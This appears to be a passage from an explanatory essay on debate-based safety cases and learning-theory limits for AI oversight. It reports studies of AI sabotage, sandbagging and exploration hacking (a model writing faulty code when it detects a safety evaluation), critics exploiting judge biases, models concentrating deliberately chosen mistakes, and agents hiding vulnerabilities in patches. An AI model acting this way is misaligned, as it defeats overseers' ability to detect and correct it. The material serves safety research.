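Suppose one of these bounds holds, and a trained system is right on all but a fraction ε of questions. Relying on it still requires evidence that training produced the players the theorem describes, and that the remaining mistakes can't do too much harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

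The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. Good play in that game means mostly correct answers.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. Mostly correct answers are enough to prevent unacceptable outcomes.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they use it mainly to locate the gaps. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment researchers for using safety cases mostly to justify a system that already exists, whereas safety-critical industries use them to guide the handling of hazards throughout a system's life.

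The debate theorems address the second claim, but Buhl and colleagues point out two remaining problems. First, a debater could define the same term differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of them would miss the inconsistency. Prover-estimator debate has no check for this. Second, a model stands in for the human judge during training, so its errors in predicting people add to people's own errors.

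### Whether training reached good play

A learning reduction takes the base error as given, and one can measure that error by sampling from the induced distribution and comparing the answers with correct labels. The corollary by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, holds only near an equilibrium, where neither player could gain much by changing strategy. This possible gain is a form of regret, and it is harder to measure than the base error because the best strategy may be one that training never tried. Finding a better strategy gives only a lower bound on the gain, and failing to find one doesn't prove that the gain is small.

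For 95% accuracy in the earlier tree with ten levels of unanimous majorities, the gap also can't exceed about 0.0001 per debate. If payoffs vary by about 0.5 from one debate to the next, estimating the average payoff that precisely takes around 25 million debates.

Buhl and colleagues suggest treating diminishing returns from further training and reasonable-looking outputs as evidence of convergence. At most, these show that training has settled, possibly at a local minimum. AISI lists as an open problem whether learning theory can be used to detect that models are stuck at one.

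Debate training can teach the critic to exploit the judge. In early runs of the mathematics experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 72.6% for training on the judge's scores without a critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The researchers think that debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge exploitation by default. A critic that wins every debate is easy to notice, but a subtler bias would be hard to find on questions without known answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still describes preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

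### Models that avoid good play

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model tries. In a common version, the model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt is equally bad, none is reinforced. A model could therefore keep a behaviour by never trying the alternative. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) defines exploration hacking as strategically altering exploration during training to influence the result. In debate, a critic might do this by never mentioning a kind of flaw that it would prefer people not to know about.

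To test whether this can work, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write subtly faulty code whenever a task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of tests without the sign and about 20% with it. In the version with the strongest training, reinforcement learning did not restore the lost performance, but fine-tuning on good solutions did so within about 100 steps. Other models could detect the behaviour from the outputs alone. Because the researchers created the behaviour deliberately, the experiment shows that it can survive training but does not show that it arises naturally. They also found that current frontier models that know enough about their training sometimes reason explicitly about holding back.

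Fine-tuning on good solutions is often not possible in oversight, because people often have no good solutions to the questions it is meant for. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests training critics hard on flaws that people already know about or have inserted. This should help with critics that hold back in general, but a critic that can recognise the inserted flaws could report only those.

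Brown, Kirch and colleagues looked for exploration hacking in debate. They first trained a critic to accept false answers to health questions, then rewarded it for catching them. A critic without the earlier training soon caught about 90% of the false answers. The critic trained to accept them started at 8% and, even with a perfect judge, reached only about 74% after 6,380 steps, though it was still improving. The gap was larger with weaker judges.

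In the second experiment, the prompt told both debaters to answer health questions wrongly. They did this clumsily and the judge penalised them, yet their accuracy improved much more slowly on health questions than on other subjects. This seems to be because improvement on other subjects stopped carrying over to health questions, which made up only 14% of training. When health questions made up half of training, accuracy improved equally fast on health and other subjects. Without the instruction to answer wrongly, improvement from training only on other subjects carried over to health questions almost completely.

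A low average error can hide such a gap. If accuracy reaches 80% on the other 86% of questions and stays at 30% on health, the average is 73%. In a companion post, Brown and colleagues list the conditions for reinforcement learning to remove a behaviour. Training must include questions that trigger the behaviour, the model must sometimes behave differently on them, the reward must reflect the difference, the algorithm must update the model based on that reward, and the change must generalise to other questions. Any of these conditions can fail even if the model isn't acting strategically, so ruling out deliberate exploration hacking doesn't establish the first claim.

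Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One proposal is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her payoff hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But the result would be the same if Bob avoided the same arguments, which is a real possibility if one model plays both sides. They say nobody currently knows how to get robust exploration guarantees.

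### A thousand mistakes in a million decisions

If the first three claims are true, ε is 0.001 and the system makes a million decisions, it will make about 1,000 mistakes. Suppose £1 billion is at stake in total, either spread evenly at £1,000 per decision or concentrated in ten decisions worth £100 million each.

| Where the harm lies | Mistakes fall at random | The model chooses its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
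| £1,000 on every decision | About £1 million | About £1 million |
| £100 million on each of ten decisions | Nothing 99% of the time; £1 million on average | £1 billion |

If mistakes are random, the expected harm is ε times the total at stake in both cases. In the concentrated case, though, a model that chooses its mistakes can cause all the harm with only ten of its 1,000 mistakes. Ruling out even one chosen mistake would require ε to be below one in a million.

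The learning theory behind these bounds limits how many mistakes occur, but not which ones. UK AISI makes this point in its 2025 research agenda, noting that the theory usually treats failures as random draws from the data, whereas in the worst case for safety, a capable model controls them strategically. The reward-seeking versions of o3 described earlier show one way this could happen, since a model that behaves well only when it expects grading makes its mistakes where nobody will check.

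Weighting errors by harm, as some reductions do, helps if the overseer knows which decisions matter. In the example, a harm-weighted error of 0.001 limits the expected harm to £1 million even if the model's mistakes fall where they do the most harm. But to be 95% confident of an error rate that low, the overseer must see the model make no mistakes on about 3,000 correctly labelled critical decisions. Such decisions are rare, and the model must not be able to tell the test cases from real ones.

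Buhl and colleagues instead assume that every mistake has the worst possible effect, and argue that a few mistakes still can't cause a disaster. They suppose that effective sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions within one run of the datacentre. For example, if a run contains 1,000 actions and ε = 0.001, it has one bad action on average. If *Z* is 10 and bad actions are independent, about one run in ten million has enough of them for sabotage. But if the model can group its bad actions, it could take ten in one run out of every ten and none in the others, with the same average.

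Besides establishing a low ε and a large *Z*, the developers must therefore support the fourth claim by either showing that the model can't concentrate its mistakes or measuring the error rate separately for each run. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from building on earlier runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. They also acknowledge that a paper could mislead without containing a false statement. Holland and colleagues identified a similar problem in debate, where a debater can pursue a hidden aim while every verdict stays correct.

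### Retraining during use

Buhl and colleagues support the third claim with online training. The developers keep using debate to evaluate the agent's actions during deployment, and they retrain the agent every *k* steps. If new kinds of question raise the agent's error rate, training on the new data should bring it back down.

This depends on what can happen before the next update. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if only average behaviour over long periods matters, because no small number of decisions can do much damage. Let *h* be the most that one decision can cost and *T* the number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to be at most about

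*h* × *k* × √*T*.

With a million decisions and retraining after each one, the bound is 1,000*h*, or 0.1% of the total at stake if each decision can cost *h*. With retraining after every 1,000 decisions, the bound is 1,000,000*h*, which equals the total at stake and so guarantees nothing. In the concentrated example, *h* is £100 million, so even retraining after each decision gives a bound of £100 billion when only £1 billion is at stake.

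The formula assumes a perfect training objective and a convex loss. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects something similar to hold if training can find the aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one. Buhl and colleagues add a term *h*ε*T* for mistakes that remain because the reward from debate is imperfect. At ε = 0.001, both terms are 1,000*h* after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first is 10,000*h* and the added term is 100,000*h*. The added term grows faster because more training doesn't remove mistakes that the reward doesn't penalize.

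Whether the stakes are low thus depends on the setting as much as on the model. Low stakes require, among other things, that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people. Buhl and colleagues say that the third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes use. They suggest applying something like online training to proposed actions before the agent carries any of them out, but expect this to solve only part of the problem.

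### More outputs and more tests

Another way to limit the damage is to average many outputs instead of relying on any single one, as UK AISI suggests. In an average of 100 estimates between 0 and 1, one bad estimate can shift the result by at most 0.01. This works for forecasts and scores, but research papers can't be averaged, so Buhl and colleagues would train a separate checker and accept a paper only if it passes *n* debates in a row. As with voting, repetition doesn't help if every debate misses the same false papers, and a model that chooses its mistakes can give the same bad answer in every sample.

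In his exchange with Dai, Christiano proposes searching repeatedly for inputs that make another model misbehave. A 10% failure rate in the search then means that 10% of the searches are wasted, not that the model under test fails on 10% of its inputs. The overseer can freeze a model that seems safe and keep searching for much longer. If each search independently has a 90% chance of finding an existing fault, the chance that four searches all miss it is 1 in 10,000.

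The plan could turn an average-case guarantee into something close to a worst-case one, which high-stakes use requires. Whether it does depends on whether the search task is easy enough for the regret argument to cover. Repeated searches may miss the same faults, and there may be dangerous inputs that no tester can produce. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the two prime factors of a certain large number. The tester can't compute those factors, but someone else might supply them later. The search would have to find such a fault by examining the model's internals, without producing the input.

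### Asking for help

A system can also abstain when it is unsure and ask a person to decide. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study the case where one mistake can be irreparable. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up losses. With a one-in-a-million risk per step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million steps is about 37%.

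"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking its human mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online sense, there is an algorithm for which the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero as the number of steps grows.

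*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) obtains a guarantee of this kind through an explicit reduction to active learning, in which a learner chooses which labels to request. The system follows an ordinary learning algorithm when its current state is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. Because even one catastrophe is unacceptable, total regret has to shrink, whereas ordinary regret bounds allow it to grow as long as the average shrinks.

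This is the closest match in the reductions literature to what high-stakes oversight needs, but its assumptions are demanding. The mentor has to know what is safe, whereas amplification and debate are meant for questions that people can't judge unaided. The system also has to follow the rule for when to ask the mentor, which a model that chooses its mistakes might not do. AISI mentions another drawback: if the system abstains on the hardest inputs, training never includes its answers to them.

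### Setting caution by observed failures

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have a method that holds the long-run rate of failures near a chosen target α, even if an adversary picks the situations. It adapts conformal prediction, a family of techniques that adjust a threshold until the observed error rate meets a target. An agent proposes several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score each action, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the default. The system picks the action with the highest value of

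usefulness − λ × penalty.

After each action, λ rises by η(1 − α) if the action was harmful and falls by ηα if it wasn't, where η is a step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe actions to offset one harmful action.

The bound follows from adding up these changes. After *t* actions, λ has changed by η × (failures − α*t*). Above some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the system always picks the default, which by assumption does no harm. So λ can never rise above λ̄ + η, and if it starts at λ₀,

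failures ≤ α*t* + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1.

In one test, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues. About half the time, the agent was instructed to hide a vulnerability in its most thorough patch. A weaker model scored each patch using ten calls, and the default was the patch that had taken the least work.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a hidden vulnerability | Issues solved |
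|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rates stayed close to their targets. But at the lower targets, the system solved only a few more issues than the default alone, which suggests that the overseers often couldn't tell bad patches from good ones.

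The guarantee requires a harmless default and feedback on whether each action did harm. Random noise or a limited delay in that feedback weakens the bound only slightly, but harm that nobody detects doesn't raise λ. The experiment avoided this problem because the researchers knew which patches carried the instruction.

The method also doesn't stop a model from selecting which decisions it fails on. In the version used for the coding test, λ can fall to zero after a long run of safe actions, and the overseers' scores then have no effect until something goes wrong. With a target of 0.001 over a million decisions, the bound allows about 1,000 failures, which could include all ten of the decisions worth £100 million. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions for such risks.
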